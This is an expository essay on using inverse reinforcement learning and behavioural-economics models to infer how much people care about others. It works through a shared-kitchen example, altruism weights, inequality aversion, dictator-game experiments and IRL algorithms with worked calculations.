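# Inferring People's Concern for Others from Observed Behaviour

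## Watching people to learn what they value

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people value from what they do. The system receives a record of behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns each situation and action a number that represents how much the person values it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting such a function from observed, optimal behaviour. Early applications included driving and flying helicopters. The same approach can also be applied to the question of how much one person cares about what happens to another. This involves three roles: the actor, who does something; the recipient, whom the act affects; and the observer, the learning system that watches them both.

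In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) built an online game in which two cooks share a kitchen and make onion soup for separate scores. The cook on the left stands a few steps from the onions, while the cook on the right has to walk to a far corner for each one. Both can reach a counter between them. The left-hand cook can help by leaving an onion on the counter instead of putting it in her own pot. This saves the other cook the walk, but it takes time that the helper could have spent on her own soup.

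An observer could explain the cook's action in several ways. She may care how her colleague gets on. She may have passed onions all week and now do it out of habit. She may expect a favour later, or the house may have a rule that whoever stands near the store supplies the others. Or she may have put the onion down in the wrong place. Drouvelis and Marx (2020) list further motives from research on charitable giving, including the "warm glow" that donors get from giving, the wish to send a signal about oneself, and social pressure. The cook's own reward, meaning what she values apart from any concern for others, might also include the total number of soups that leave the kitchen, in which case she would pass the onion without caring about her colleague.

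A single pass could come from care, habit, hope of a favour in return, obedience or a mistake, and an observer can distinguish these only when the circumstances change. A cook who cares should pass more readily when the colleague's walk gets longer, and should stop when the colleague's pot is full. A cook acting from habit would keep passing as before. One who hopes for a favour in return should become less willing to pass in the last seconds of a shift with a stranger, one who is obeying a rule should stop when the manager drops it, and passes made by mistake should be rare. So a few recordings of different scenes may help the observer more than a thousand of the same scene.

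### Situations, actions and rewards

To calculate anything, the observer needs a formal description of the kitchen, usually a Markov decision process. It starts with a set of situations (called "states" in the literature), each specifying where each cook stands, what each is holding, how full the pots are and how much time remains. In each situation the actor can do certain things, such as take a step, pick something up or wait. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next situation, and the reward function assigns its numbers. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, for instance "when the colleague is empty-handed, pass the onion three times in ten".

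"Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present situation and action. If the description of a situation leaves out who helped whom in the last round, the observer cannot represent a cook who returns favours, so it has to explain her behaviour some other way.

The remaining ingredient is the discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The actor's aim is then to make the expected value of

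R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

as large as possible, where s and a are the situation and action at each step. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the cook values a delivered soup at 1 and everything else at 0. A soup ten steps away is worth 0.95¹⁰ to her now, about 0.60. If passing an onion delays that soup by six steps, its worth falls to 0.95¹⁶, about 0.44. Counting only that soup, the pass costs her 0.16, and a cook with this reward function would never make it.

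We can also run the calculation backwards. She passed the onion, so if people nearly always do what they value most, passing it must have brought her something she valued at 0.16 or more. This assumption about how preferences lead to actions is called a behaviour model, and IRL requires one. The calculation gives only a minimum value for the pass. It doesn't show whether she valued the colleague's soup, an expected favour or avoiding a scolding.

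### Copying, feedback and inference

The most direct way to learn from people is to copy them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour cloning as the basic form of imitation. The system collects pairs of situations and expert actions, then fits a policy that reproduces the actions as closely as possible, without using a reward function. When the copy acts by itself, small errors lead it into situations the expert never reached. It has no examples to follow there, so it makes more errors and drifts further from what the expert did. An algorithm called DAGGER addresses this by letting the copy act, asking the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, and training it again. This requires an expert who is available to answer, so it would not suit two cooks in the middle of a shift.

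People give feedback by picking the better of two courses of events, or by rewarding or punishing what the system has just done. In the kitchen, a researcher might ask the cook whether she prefers a shift in which each cook finishes four soups or one in which she finishes five and her colleague two. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both feedback and demonstrations as choices from a set of options. A comparison has only two options, both known to the observer, whereas a demonstration is more informative because the person chose it from every course of action she could have taken. In the paper's example, a small grid world with a rug to avoid and a goal to reach, one demonstration rules out more reward functions than one comparison, because both of the compared paths reach the goal and so the comparison doesn't show whether the goal is worth reaching.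 But the observer has to guess which options the person had when she gave a demonstration, and it may guess wrong. If a cook carries her onion past the shared counter, for example, the observer may conclude that she refused to help when she didn't know she could leave it there.

IRL uses the same records as copying but infers the reward function behind them. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. If it copies the expert, it learns to turn right at a particular intersection. With IRL, it could learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and then plan a route through streets the expert never drove.

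The main argument for inferring rewards is that they transfer to new situations better than copied behaviour does. If someone moves the shared counter to the other side of the kitchen, a system that copied the habit of turning right with the onion will put it on the floor. A system that learned a reward function valuing an onion in the colleague's hands can work out a new way to get it there. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) adds that even slight changes in an environment are likely to make a learned policy unusable, whereas a reward function may only need extending to new situations.

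*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) illustrates copying at its worst. The copied policy follows the expert wherever the expert went and picks actions at random everywhere else, and its behaviour can become meaningless in a new environment. This is somewhat unfair to copying, since a neural network would extrapolate rather than act at random. But nothing in its training pushes that extrapolation towards the action that helps.

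An inferred reward function could transfer to a new setting, but this is not guaranteed. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, under the standard behaviour models, an inferred reward function may no longer recommend the right behaviour once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, even if the behaviour model is exactly right. Only a change in the starting situation is safe. In the kitchen, for example, the system might learn to value an onion on the shared counter, when the cook valued an onion in her colleague's hands. In the original kitchen the two amount to the same thing. But if the counter is moved out of the colleague's reach, the system will keep piling up onions that nobody can use.

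A machine should not simply adopt the reward function it infers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that a robot can learn that people want coffee by watching them in the morning, but that nobody wants the robot to want coffee itself. Similarly, an estimate that the cook gives little weight to her colleague's soup describes the cook, and gives a kitchen robot no reason to neglect the colleague.

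### Learning without explicit reward

Researchers often describe this setting as one "without explicit reward", meaning that the observer has no number attached to each act, such as points, a payment or a star rating. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the data as a log of situations, actions and next situations, and says the problem is "inverse" because the rewards are missing. Economists have long worked with such logs, for example when they estimate what workers value from the job offers they accept. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked from observed behaviour because, in a task such as driving, people can show how they balance their aims far more easily than they can write that balance down.

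A visible score does not necessarily reveal what a player values. The game that Oliveira and colleagues used displayed and logged both players' scores, but a player's score rose by 10 for each soup that player delivered and did not change when they passed an onion. Someone who valued only their own score would have had little reason to pass one. Some players did pass onions, for reasons the score did not record.

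### When nobody is teaching

In this literature, a demonstration is any recorded sequence of situations and actions from which the observer learns, whether or not anyone meant to show anything. Intention still matters a good deal, because a person who knows that a machine is learning from them may act to make themselves understood. In third-party observation, the observer watches an interaction it takes no part in, and the people involved are pursuing their own goals rather than trying to inform it.

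Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that standard IRL assumes people act as if no robot existed. They regard this as a weakness, and it is one for teaching, because making coffee efficiently is a poor way to show a newcomer where the spare coffee is or what to do when somebody leaves the pot on the hot plate. They prove that acting as if alone is, in general, not the best way to teach. The assumption is closer to the truth for third parties, but it still doesn't fit exactly because the two cooks respond to each other. The left-hand cook may be using the onion to send her colleague a message, even if she sends the observer none.

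*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when an observer mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching, or the reverse. In its example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to find out whether walking on the grass is too. If grass is allowed, a person going about their day is equally likely to walk on either, while a person who wants to teach the robot will walk on the grass. The robot sees someone on the pavement. Suppose it starts from even odds and assumes that nobody walks on forbidden grass. If it believes the person was just walking, it should put the probability that grass is forbidden at two-thirds. If it believes the person was teaching, it should be certain, since a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed.

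In the kitchen example, an observer that assumes the cook is trying to teach it will interpret each onion she keeps as a deliberate sign that she doesn't care about others, when she may just have been busy.

Milli and Dragan prove that, when a person and a robot share a payoff, a robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching does at least as badly as one that mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour. The step in the proof that matters for observing third parties is close to a truism: if people are not teaching, no assumption can do better than assuming they are not. Milli and Dragan also tested observers on records from an experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which sixty people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. One group played only for themselves, while the other also earned the points scored by a later learner who was shown their route. The observer had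 to work out which of eight possible scoring rules applied. An observer that assumed teaching did worst with the people who were just playing, as the theory predicts. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than an observer that assumed ordinary behaviour with the people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, which hurts an observer that relies on it. This was one small task with few candidate answers, but its results agree with the common-sense view that an observer of third parties should not assume they are teaching.

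### Behaviour, preference and welfare

The phrase "what the cook values" has been too broad so far. Behaviour is what a person does, preference is how they rank the things they could do or get, and welfare is how well things go for them. IRL is a way to infer preference from behaviour, and the inference can be wrong.

A field experiment on charity shows how large the gap can be. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, sent fund-raisers to 7,668 households around Chicago. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before with the hour of the visit, and some flyers included a box to tick to decline it. The warning should lead people who enjoy giving to stay home and people who give because they can't bear to say no to go out.

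A flyer announcing a fundraiser's visit cut the share of households that opened the door by 9 per cent, and a flyer with a box to tick to decline the visit cut it by 23 per cent. With the box, the share that gave to a local children's hospital fell by 28 per cent. The drop was in gifts of up to ten dollars, while larger gifts did not fall. DellaVigna and colleagues fitted a model to these results and to a companion survey experiment. They estimate that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the encounter, and that a visit on behalf of the hospital left the average household worse off by the equivalent of $1.10.

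An observer would have recorded an act of generosity at each of those doors. The drop in giving has other possible explanations. For instance, the flyer may have made the charity look second-rate, but that doesn't easily explain why larger gifts did not fall. The finding is also limited to requests at the door, and the same people may give elsewhere out of real concern. An easy way to avoid being asked separated the willing givers from the unwilling. The kitchen game had no equivalent, and Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured behaviour and did not examine the players' beliefs or intentions.

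The $1.10 is a loss of welfare in the economist's sense, which counts people as worse off when they get less of what they prefer. But people also want things that are bad for them, such as another cigarette, or one more hour at work when they need sleep. This makes it harder for an observer to measure concern, because the recipient's behaviour is difficult to interpret as well as the actor's. When the colleague snatches up the onion, the observer has evidence that he wanted it, but much weaker evidence that it did him any good. The cook may care about what he wants or about what is good for him. If she holds an onion back because he is exhausted and ought to stop, she is acting out of concern for him, but the log will show a refusal.

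## How concern for others is written as a number

Before an observer can estimate how much the cook cares about her colleague, it needs a number to estimate. The simplest candidate is a single weight inside the actor's reward function. Let p be the actor's own payoff from an act and q the recipient's. The actor then values the act at

u = p + λq

where λ, the altruism weight, is how much she values one unit of his welfare relative to one unit of her own. At λ = 0 she looks only at her own payoff. At λ = 1 she counts his gains as fully as hers and picks whatever makes the total largest. At λ = −1 she wants to be as far ahead of him as possible, and would pay up to a dollar to cost him one. Someone with a λ of 0.5 would give up as much as 50 cents to get the other person a dollar.

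Several lines of research use this weight under different names. Jack Sawyer's 1966 altruism scale put cooperative people at 1, individualists at 0 and competitors at −1. Evolutionary psychologists call λ the welfare tradeoff ratio and think that people constantly estimate it in one another. *Why Motive Matters* (Williams, Votruba and Eagle, 2025) uses this idea to explain why jurors want to know a defendant's motive even where the law makes it irrelevant. On this account, the motive suggests how little weight the offender gave the victim, and so how he might treat the juror. The paper describes an experiment in which people thought better of someone who waded into shark-infested shallows to catch crabs than of someone who broke a watch picking strawberries. Both added the same amount to the group's food, but the greater sacrifice was evidence of a higher λ.

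Social psychologists study concern for others as social value orientation. The *Ring Measure of Social Values*, a questionnaire with 24 choices between payoffs for oneself and another person, classifies people as competitive, individualistic, cooperative or altruistic. The first three types put a weight λ of −1, 0 and 1, respectively, on the other person's payoff. An altruist in this scheme maximises the other person's payoff and ignores their own, which no finite λ can represent.

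Newer versions of the measure replace the categories with an angle, which can be converted into λ. Suppose the actor can pick any point on a circle of radius r around an even split of 50 each. The point at angle θ pays her 50 + r cos θ and pays the recipient 50 + r sin θ, so apart from a constant she values it at r(cos θ + λ sin θ). This value is largest where its slope, r(−sin θ + λ cos θ), is zero, which means tan θ = λ. Her angle is therefore arctan λ, which is 45 degrees for a λ of 1, zero for a λ of 0 and −45 degrees for a λ of −1. The altruist who ignores her own payoff has an angle of 90 degrees.

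Historically, the main difference between the two traditions is that psychologists treated social value orientation as a stable trait that a person shows towards strangers in general, while the welfare tradeoff ratio is specific to a pair of people. The cook may have one λ for her colleague and another for the manager.

### What one choice reveals

Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, start with a single choice. Alice can keep $5, leaving Bob with nothing, or she can give Bob $10 and get nothing herself. Keeping is worth 5 to her and giving is worth 10λ, where λ is how much she values a dollar for Bob relative to a dollar for herself. She gives if λ is above 0.5 and keeps if it is below, so her choice shows only which side of 0.5 her λ is on. If she keeps the money, she may value Bob's dollar at 49 cents, or she may wish him harm.

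The pass in the kitchen gave the same kind of threshold. The cook lost 0.16 by making it, so if her colleague gained 0.32 and care was her only motive, her λ was at least 0.5.

More choices narrow the range, but slowly. If λ lies somewhere between −2 and 3, finding it to within 0.5 takes nine such choices with different thresholds, and finding it to within 0.1 takes 49. Adding options to each choice narrows the range faster. If Alice can also pick $5 for each of them, one choice can separate three ranges of λ, which would otherwise take two choices. She will keep everything when her λ is negative, take the even split when it is between 0 and 1, and give Bob the $10 when it is above 1.

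The SVO Slider Measure, a widely used test of social value orientation, has the same problem, even though people answer by moving six sliders. Each slider trades one person's payoff for the other's at a fixed rate, so anyone who follows the λ model chooses one end. The sliders are in effect six either-or choices, with thresholds at λ values of about −0.43, 0, 0.41, 0.43, 1 and 2.33. People with λs of 0.1 and 0.4 should therefore give identical answers.

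Qi and colleagues get round this with a slider on which the rate of exchange changes as it moves. At position x it pays

to the actor: p = −ax² + b
to the recipient: q = 2ax + c

where a, b and c are constants that set the scale. Moving the slider a small step to the right adds 2a per unit to the recipient's payoff and takes 2ax from the actor's, so the price of giving him one more dollar is exactly x dollars. Near zero, helping is almost free, and at x = 1 it costs a dollar for a dollar. She should keep moving until the price reaches the most she is willing to pay, which is λ. The algebra confirms it. Putting both payoffs into u = p + λq gives

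u = −a(x − λ)² + aλ² + b + cλ

and only the first term depends on x. It is largest, at zero, when x = λ. The position where she leaves the slider is her altruism weight, provided it lies within the slider's range. They call the device the Lambda Slider.

### Testing the slider

In the first experiment, the slider ran from −2 to 2. At zero, the participant received 70 points and the other person 50. At 2, they received 25 and 95, and at −2 they received 25 and 5, so a spiteful participant also lost points. Forty people took part online, and the analysis included the 30 who passed the attention checks. Each participant listed ten people they knew, from family to adversaries, and divided imaginary points with them.

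Participants' two Lambda Slider answers about the same person correlated at 0.86. The figure for the SVO Slider Measure was 0.95, but that measure averages six responses, and Qi and colleagues calculate that averaging three on the Lambda Slider would make it equally reliable. The two measures correlated with each other at 0.87. On average, participants had a λ of 0.86 towards the person they felt closest to and −0.86 towards the most distant, so they would have given up almost a dollar to take a dollar away from the latter. This spread is a good reason to assign λ to a pair of people rather than to an individual. It also raises the correlation between repeated answers, because relationships are easier to rank consistently when they differ widely. The slider's measured reliability would probably be lower among a dozen colleagues who all get on fairly well.

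Qi and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether participants were weighing payoffs or just treating the slider as a scale from "mean" to "nice" and placing each acquaintance somewhere along it. They tested 20 people, analysed data from 16, and used sliders with shifted ranges. Someone with a λ of 1 should stop three-quarters of the way along the original slider, but only 56 per cent of the way along one that runs from −1.25 to 2.75. Someone who is just being "fairly nice" should stop at the same place on both. The participants' positions shifted, though somewhat less than the λ model predicts, and a comparison of the two explanations overwhelmingly favoured the λ model.

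The points in these experiments were imaginary. A third experiment, which recruited 90 people and kept 76, added a choice about real money. Participants used the slider for five people they knew and for a named victim of the 2023 wildfires on Maui, then split a real $2 between themselves and a relief fund. Their λ towards the victim correlated with the donation at about 0.45 on two versions of the slider and 0.35 on a third. These correlations are respectable for one answer to a hypothetical question, and close to the 0.42 that earlier researchers found for the six-response measure in a laboratory giving game. Even a correlation of 0.45 leaves about four-fifths of the variation in giving unexplained.

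The estimated level of λ is harder to accept than the correlation. On one version of the slider the average λ towards the victim was 1.15, and anyone with a λ above 1 should have donated the whole $2, but donations totalled $65.01, or about 72 cents per person. Perhaps people are more generous with imaginary points, or cared less about a fund than about a named person. The model also treats a dollar as worth the same to both people, which Qi and colleagues say may not be exactly true. If participants thought a dollar would do more good for someone who had been through a wildfire, their λ would come out high even if they cared about the victim's welfare no more than anyone else's.

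### When it matters who is ahead

In the first experiment, an unusually large number of answers were exactly 0.67, where the slider paid both people 65. Many participants seem to have been looking for an equal split, although the basic model includes no preference for equal splits.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of 1999 accounts for this by supposing that people dislike inequality in itself. An actor who is ahead loses g for each unit of her lead (g for guilt), and an actor who is behind loses e for each unit of the gap (e for envy). When she is ahead,

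u = p − g(p − q) = (1 − g)p + gq

Dividing by 1 − g changes no choice she would make, and it puts the expression back into the basic form, with λ = g/(1 − g). When she is behind,

u = p − e(q − p) = (1 + e)p − eq

and the same step gives λ = −e/(1 + e). Suppose her guilt is 0.4 and her envy 0.5. Her λ is then 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, while she is ahead, and −0.5/1.5, or −0.33, while she is behind. She will pay up to 67 cents to give the other person a dollar until he catches up, and once he has overtaken her she'll pay up to 33 cents to take a dollar away from him.

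A cook like this would pass onions all morning while she was two soups ahead, then start blocking the counter after lunch. An observer that saw only the morning would think she was generous. An observer that averaged her two λ values would get 0.17, which is too low for the morning and too high for the afternoon.

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) offered a more flexible version. The actor values an outcome at (1 − w)p + wq, where w can differ depending on whether she is ahead or behind, and falls if the other person has behaved badly. Fehr and Schmidt's actor is the special case in which w is positive when she is ahead and negative when she is behind. But w can also be positive in both cases and larger when she is ahead, as one would expect of somebody who cares about the total and especially about whoever has least. A choice between $5 each and $5 for herself with $10 for the other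 person separates the two types. Giving him the extra $5 costs her nothing, so an actor whose w stays positive does it, while the envious actor, whose w is negative when she is behind, refuses.

People who say they dislike inequality may be worrying about the poorest person. Ueshima and Kameda (2021), in *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, asked 36 students in Tokyo to choose 48 times between two ways of paying three strangers. One option had the larger total, while the other was more equal and gave the poorest person more. They tracked the mouse as the students chose and found that, starting about half a second after the options appeared, its path depended more on what the poorest person stood to gain than on how evenly the money was spread. The students had no money of their own at stake, so the experiment can't show what they would have chosen if they themselves had less than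 others.

Qi and colleagues designed their third experiment partly to measure this. They added a single term to the basic model,

u = p + λq − κ|p − q|

where κ is the strength of the dislike of inequality, and used three sliders: one on which the participant was always ahead, one on which they were always behind, and one on which it depended on the position. Under the basic model the answers should have matched. In fact the average position was 1.04 when participants were always ahead, 0.08 when they were always behind and 0.22 on the mixed slider.

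The two extreme sliders are enough to recover both λ and κ because they give two equations with two unknowns. The best position is (λ + κ)/(1 − κ) for someone who is ahead and (λ − κ)/(1 + κ) for someone who is behind. Substituting the average positions gives rough estimates of 0.41 for λ and 0.31 for κ. Participants varied widely in κ, and those with a higher κ tended to make donations closer to an even split of the $2 (correlation 0.34).

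Ignoring κ can hide large differences between people. On the slider from the first experiment, everyone with a κ of 0.3 and a λ between 0.17 and 1.17 should choose the equal split, and the observer would estimate λ as 0.67 for all of them. The meaning of λ also depends on which other terms are in the model. The cook with a guilt of 0.4 and an envy of 0.5 has a κ of 0.43 and a λ of −0.05 in this version. Both descriptions predict the same choices, but in the first she cares about her colleague when she is ahead, and in the second she cares about equality and hardly at all about him.

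There is some physiological evidence that people's concern for others when they have less than the other person can change separately from their concern when they have more. In *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026) applied weak alternating currents to people's heads while they chose between two divisions of money. Currents designed to synchronise a frontal and a parietal region at a high frequency made generous choices more common, specifically when the participant had less than the other person. The overall effect was small, with generous choices rising from 15 per cent under sham stimulation to 16 per cent.

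### Helping without concern

In every model so far, the actor cares about her own payoff, the recipient's or the gap between them. But the cook may also have passed the onion to repay or earn a favour (reciprocity), to look generous (reputation), or because others in the kitchen expect it (norms).

If the observer's model leaves out these motives, the estimate of λ will include their effect. Suppose Alice must choose between keeping $5 and giving Bob $10, her λ is only 0.2, and she would pay $4 to avoid looking mean. Giving is worth 2 + 4 = 6 to her and keeping is worth 5, so she gives, and the observer concludes that her λ is above 0.5. Qi and colleagues accept this, defining the welfare tradeoff ratio as the sum of all the social forces on a decision, including norms and reputation. That ratio may be good enough for predicting her next choice in a similar setting, but it is a poor guide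 to what she'll do when nobody is looking.

Economists have tried to remove rival motives with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. The players never meet again, so the giver is neither repaying a favour nor hoping for one. Usually more than 60 per cent of people give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the money. For years many researchers took these gifts as a measure of concern for others.

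Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006) doubted this idea and tested it in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* with a choice between two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and option B paid each of them $5. In the basic model, B is better for anyone whose weight on the recipient's payoff, λ, is above 0.25, and 74 per cent of dictators chose it. Other dictators saw their own payoffs but not the recipient's. A coin toss had determined whether the recipient's payoffs were the same as before or swapped, with A paying the recipient $5 and B paying $1. These dictators could click a button to find out which, free of charge.

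A dictator who doesn't click to find out which option helps the recipient does better with A, because A gives the dictator more and the recipient can expect $3 either way. Choosing A is then worth 6 + 3λ. A dictator who clicks can choose whichever option helps the recipient, which is worth 5.5 + 5λ on average. Clicking is therefore better whenever λ is above 0.25, which is also the condition for choosing B with full information. About three-quarters of the dictators should therefore have clicked, but only about half did. Where the recipient's interests conflicted with the dictator's, the share choosing the fair option fell from 74 per cent with full information to 37 per cent when dictators had to click for it.

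Larson and Capra's replication, *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009), removed two possible reasons for not pressing the button: the effort it took and the delay to payment. Dictators had to open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the recipient's payoffs, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. They paid in cash from envelopes, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Fair choices fell from 78 to 22 per cent, and 53 per cent of dictators picked the folder that kept them ignorant. The study had 54 students, half of them recipients, so these percentages are based on a handful of people in each condition. Larger samples show an effect in the same direction. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, found that 40 per cent avoid easily available information about how their choice affects someone else, and that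 altruistic choices fall by 15.6 percentage points as a result, well under half the drop in the original experiment.

The missing generosity was not necessarily all for show. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) points out that the original argument did not separate several explanations. A dictator who doesn't look may worry less about what others will think. She may feel less bound by the norm of fairness when there are innocent reasons for not looking, such as being short of time or not wanting to pry. Or she may be avoiding guilt. Guilt matters for λ because it is hard to explain why someone would feel guilty about harming a stranger she doesn't care about at all. Some of these dictators may have a modest concern for the other person but prefer not to have to act on it.

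In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) changed the dictators' options and kept their information the same. He gave both players $5 and the dictator $5 more. When dictators could only give, 71 per cent of them did. In another group, dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, and 35 per cent gave something. In a group that could take up to $5, only 10 per cent gave, and the average dictator took $2.48.

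None of the payoff models predicts this. In each of them, a dictator who would give a dollar or two under the original options likes taking money even less than keeping her extra $5, so adding an option to take should not change her choice. List's explanation is that people infer what the situation calls for from the options they are given. Giving nothing looks quite decent if a person could have taken money instead, but without that option it is the meanest thing she can do. He grants that his experiment cannot establish the mechanism, and the give-only group had just 24 dictators. However, Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar pattern in a game where dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two.

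List's last group could also take up to $5, but everybody had first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity. Only 6 per cent gave, 28 per cent took, and 66 per cent kept their own $10 and left the other person with $5. The basic model predicts that almost nobody would do this. Each dollar one person loses goes to the other, so a dictator with a λ below 1 should take the full $5 and one with a λ above 1 should give all she can. Fehr and Schmidt's version has the same problem, since a dictator with guilt below 0.5 should take and one with guilt above 0.5 should give until both have the same amount. A rule against taking what someone else has earned easily explains the result, and a person can follow that rule without caring about the other person's welfare.

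## How inverse reinforcement learning works

Suppose Alice chooses four times between keeping $5 and giving Bob $10, and gives three times. The basic model predicts that she will always give if her λ is above 0.5 and never give if it is below, so neither case fits her choices. Real behaviour is often inconsistent in this way. IRL methods differ mainly in how they handle such inconsistency and how they choose among the many reward functions that fit the same behaviour.

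Most inverse reinforcement learning methods start with a guess at a person's reward function and repeatedly improve it. In each round, the observer computes how somebody with that reward function would behave, compares the result with the person's recorded behaviour, and adjusts the guess to reduce the difference.

Computing the behaviour is usually the expensive part. For Alice it takes one subtraction, but a cook who passes an onion gives up time now for consequences many steps later. The observer therefore calculates a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, the discounted reward the actor can expect if she takes a now and does the best she can afterwards:

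Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the best Q in the next situation)

Each Q depends on the Qs that come after it, so the computer starts with arbitrary numbers and applies the equation repeatedly until the numbers barely change. In the simplest methods, it repeats this whole process for every new guess about the person's rewards.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the actor always behaves optimally, and describes the set of all reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal. Suppose the reward R depends only on the situation. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities when the actor takes her observed action, and Pₐ the table when she takes some other action a. The long-run value of each situation is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges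 to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from there. The reward for the present situation is the same whatever the actor does, so her action is optimal if it leads to a future at least as good as any alternative would. That means P₁V must be at least PₐV in every situation, or

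(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative a

If Alice always gave, this test would reduce to 10λ ≥ 5, so every λ from 0.5 upwards would pass. A reward function that is zero everywhere would also pass, because it gives all her actions the same reward.

To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function that makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Slides from Brown University (2024) describe two additions to this rule: a cap on the size of any reward, since the margin could otherwise grow without limit, and a penalty that favours reward functions with few non-zero entries.

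This rule can affect an observer's estimate of concern more than the data does. If the weight on Alice's own payoff is fixed at 1, the margin in favour of giving is 10λ − 5, which grows with λ. For the same behaviour by Alice, the program returns the highest λ the cap allows when the penalty on λ is light, and 0.5, the lowest λ that fits, when the penalty is heavy.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, point out two practical problems. The method needs a good estimate of what the actor does in every situation, including those she rarely visits. In some environments, there is also no margin to maximise because every action ties with another. Alice's real record of three gifts and one refusal causes a similar difficulty. All four choices are optimal only if λ is exactly 0.5, but she is then indifferent, so the model doesn't predict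 how often she will give.

### Matching what the actor achieves

Abbeel and Ng set themselves an easier goal, which was to find a policy that does as well as the actor's even if the reward function behind it is wrong. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). For Alice, the features φ could be the dollars she gets and the dollars Bob gets, and the weights w say how much she values each. They then defined the feature expectations of a policy π as the discounted total of each feature that it produces on average:

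μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The value of a policy is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights. If the weights have a total size of at most 1, a policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the actor's is at most ε worse than hers. The observer can therefore match her performance without knowing what she wants.

The algorithm builds a collection of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. At each step, it finds the weights under which the actor's recorded behaviour scores higher than every policy in the collection by the largest possible margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. The algorithm stops when no weights give a margin greater than ε. At that point, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within ε of the actor's.

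Alice's four choices gave her an average of $1.25 and Bob an average of $7.50. Suppose the algorithm starts with a policy of always keeping, which yields $5 for Alice and $0 for Bob. In the simpler of its two versions, the new weights are Alice's and Bob's averages minus what this policy yields, which gives −3.75 on her own money and 7.50 on Bob's. The best policy for these weights is to always give, which yields $0 for Alice and $10 for Bob. Keeping a quarter of the time and giving three-quarters of the time matches the averages from Alice's choices exactly, so the algorithm stops.

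The learner has reproduced Alice's behaviour perfectly, using a reward function under which she would pay to get rid of her money. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the true reward function, and their guarantees do not depend on recovering it.

Those guarantees include a number of demonstrations that is sufficient. With k features and an allowed failure probability of δ, it is

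m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

With two features, a discount factor of 0.95, a 5 per cent chance of failure and an ε of 2 on a scale where values run up to 20, the worst-case requirement is about 1,750 demonstrations, though far fewer may be enough in practice. If the actor's reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest discrepancy. These guarantees are useful for a machine that has to drive a car as well as its teacher does, but they do not limit the error in λ.

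### Softmax choice

To learn about λ from an imperfect record, the observer needs a behaviour model that says how often lapses happen. The usual one is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / (the sum of exp(βQ(s, a′)) over all available actions a′)

The consistency parameter β measures how reliably the actor picks the option they value more. With two options, the chance of picking the first is 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is how much more the actor values the first than the second.

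Suppose Alice's λ is 0.6. Giving is then worth 6 to her and keeping is worth 5, so d is 1. She gives half the time if β is 0, 52 per cent of the time if it is 0.1, 73 per cent if it is 1, and almost always if it is 10. The more she would lose by a mistake, the less often she makes it. If her λ were 0, a gift would cost her 5 and get her nothing she valued, and with β at 1 she would make one only about once in 150 choices. β is measured per dollar here, so if the observer measured the payoffs in cents, it would have to divide β by 100 to get the same predictions.

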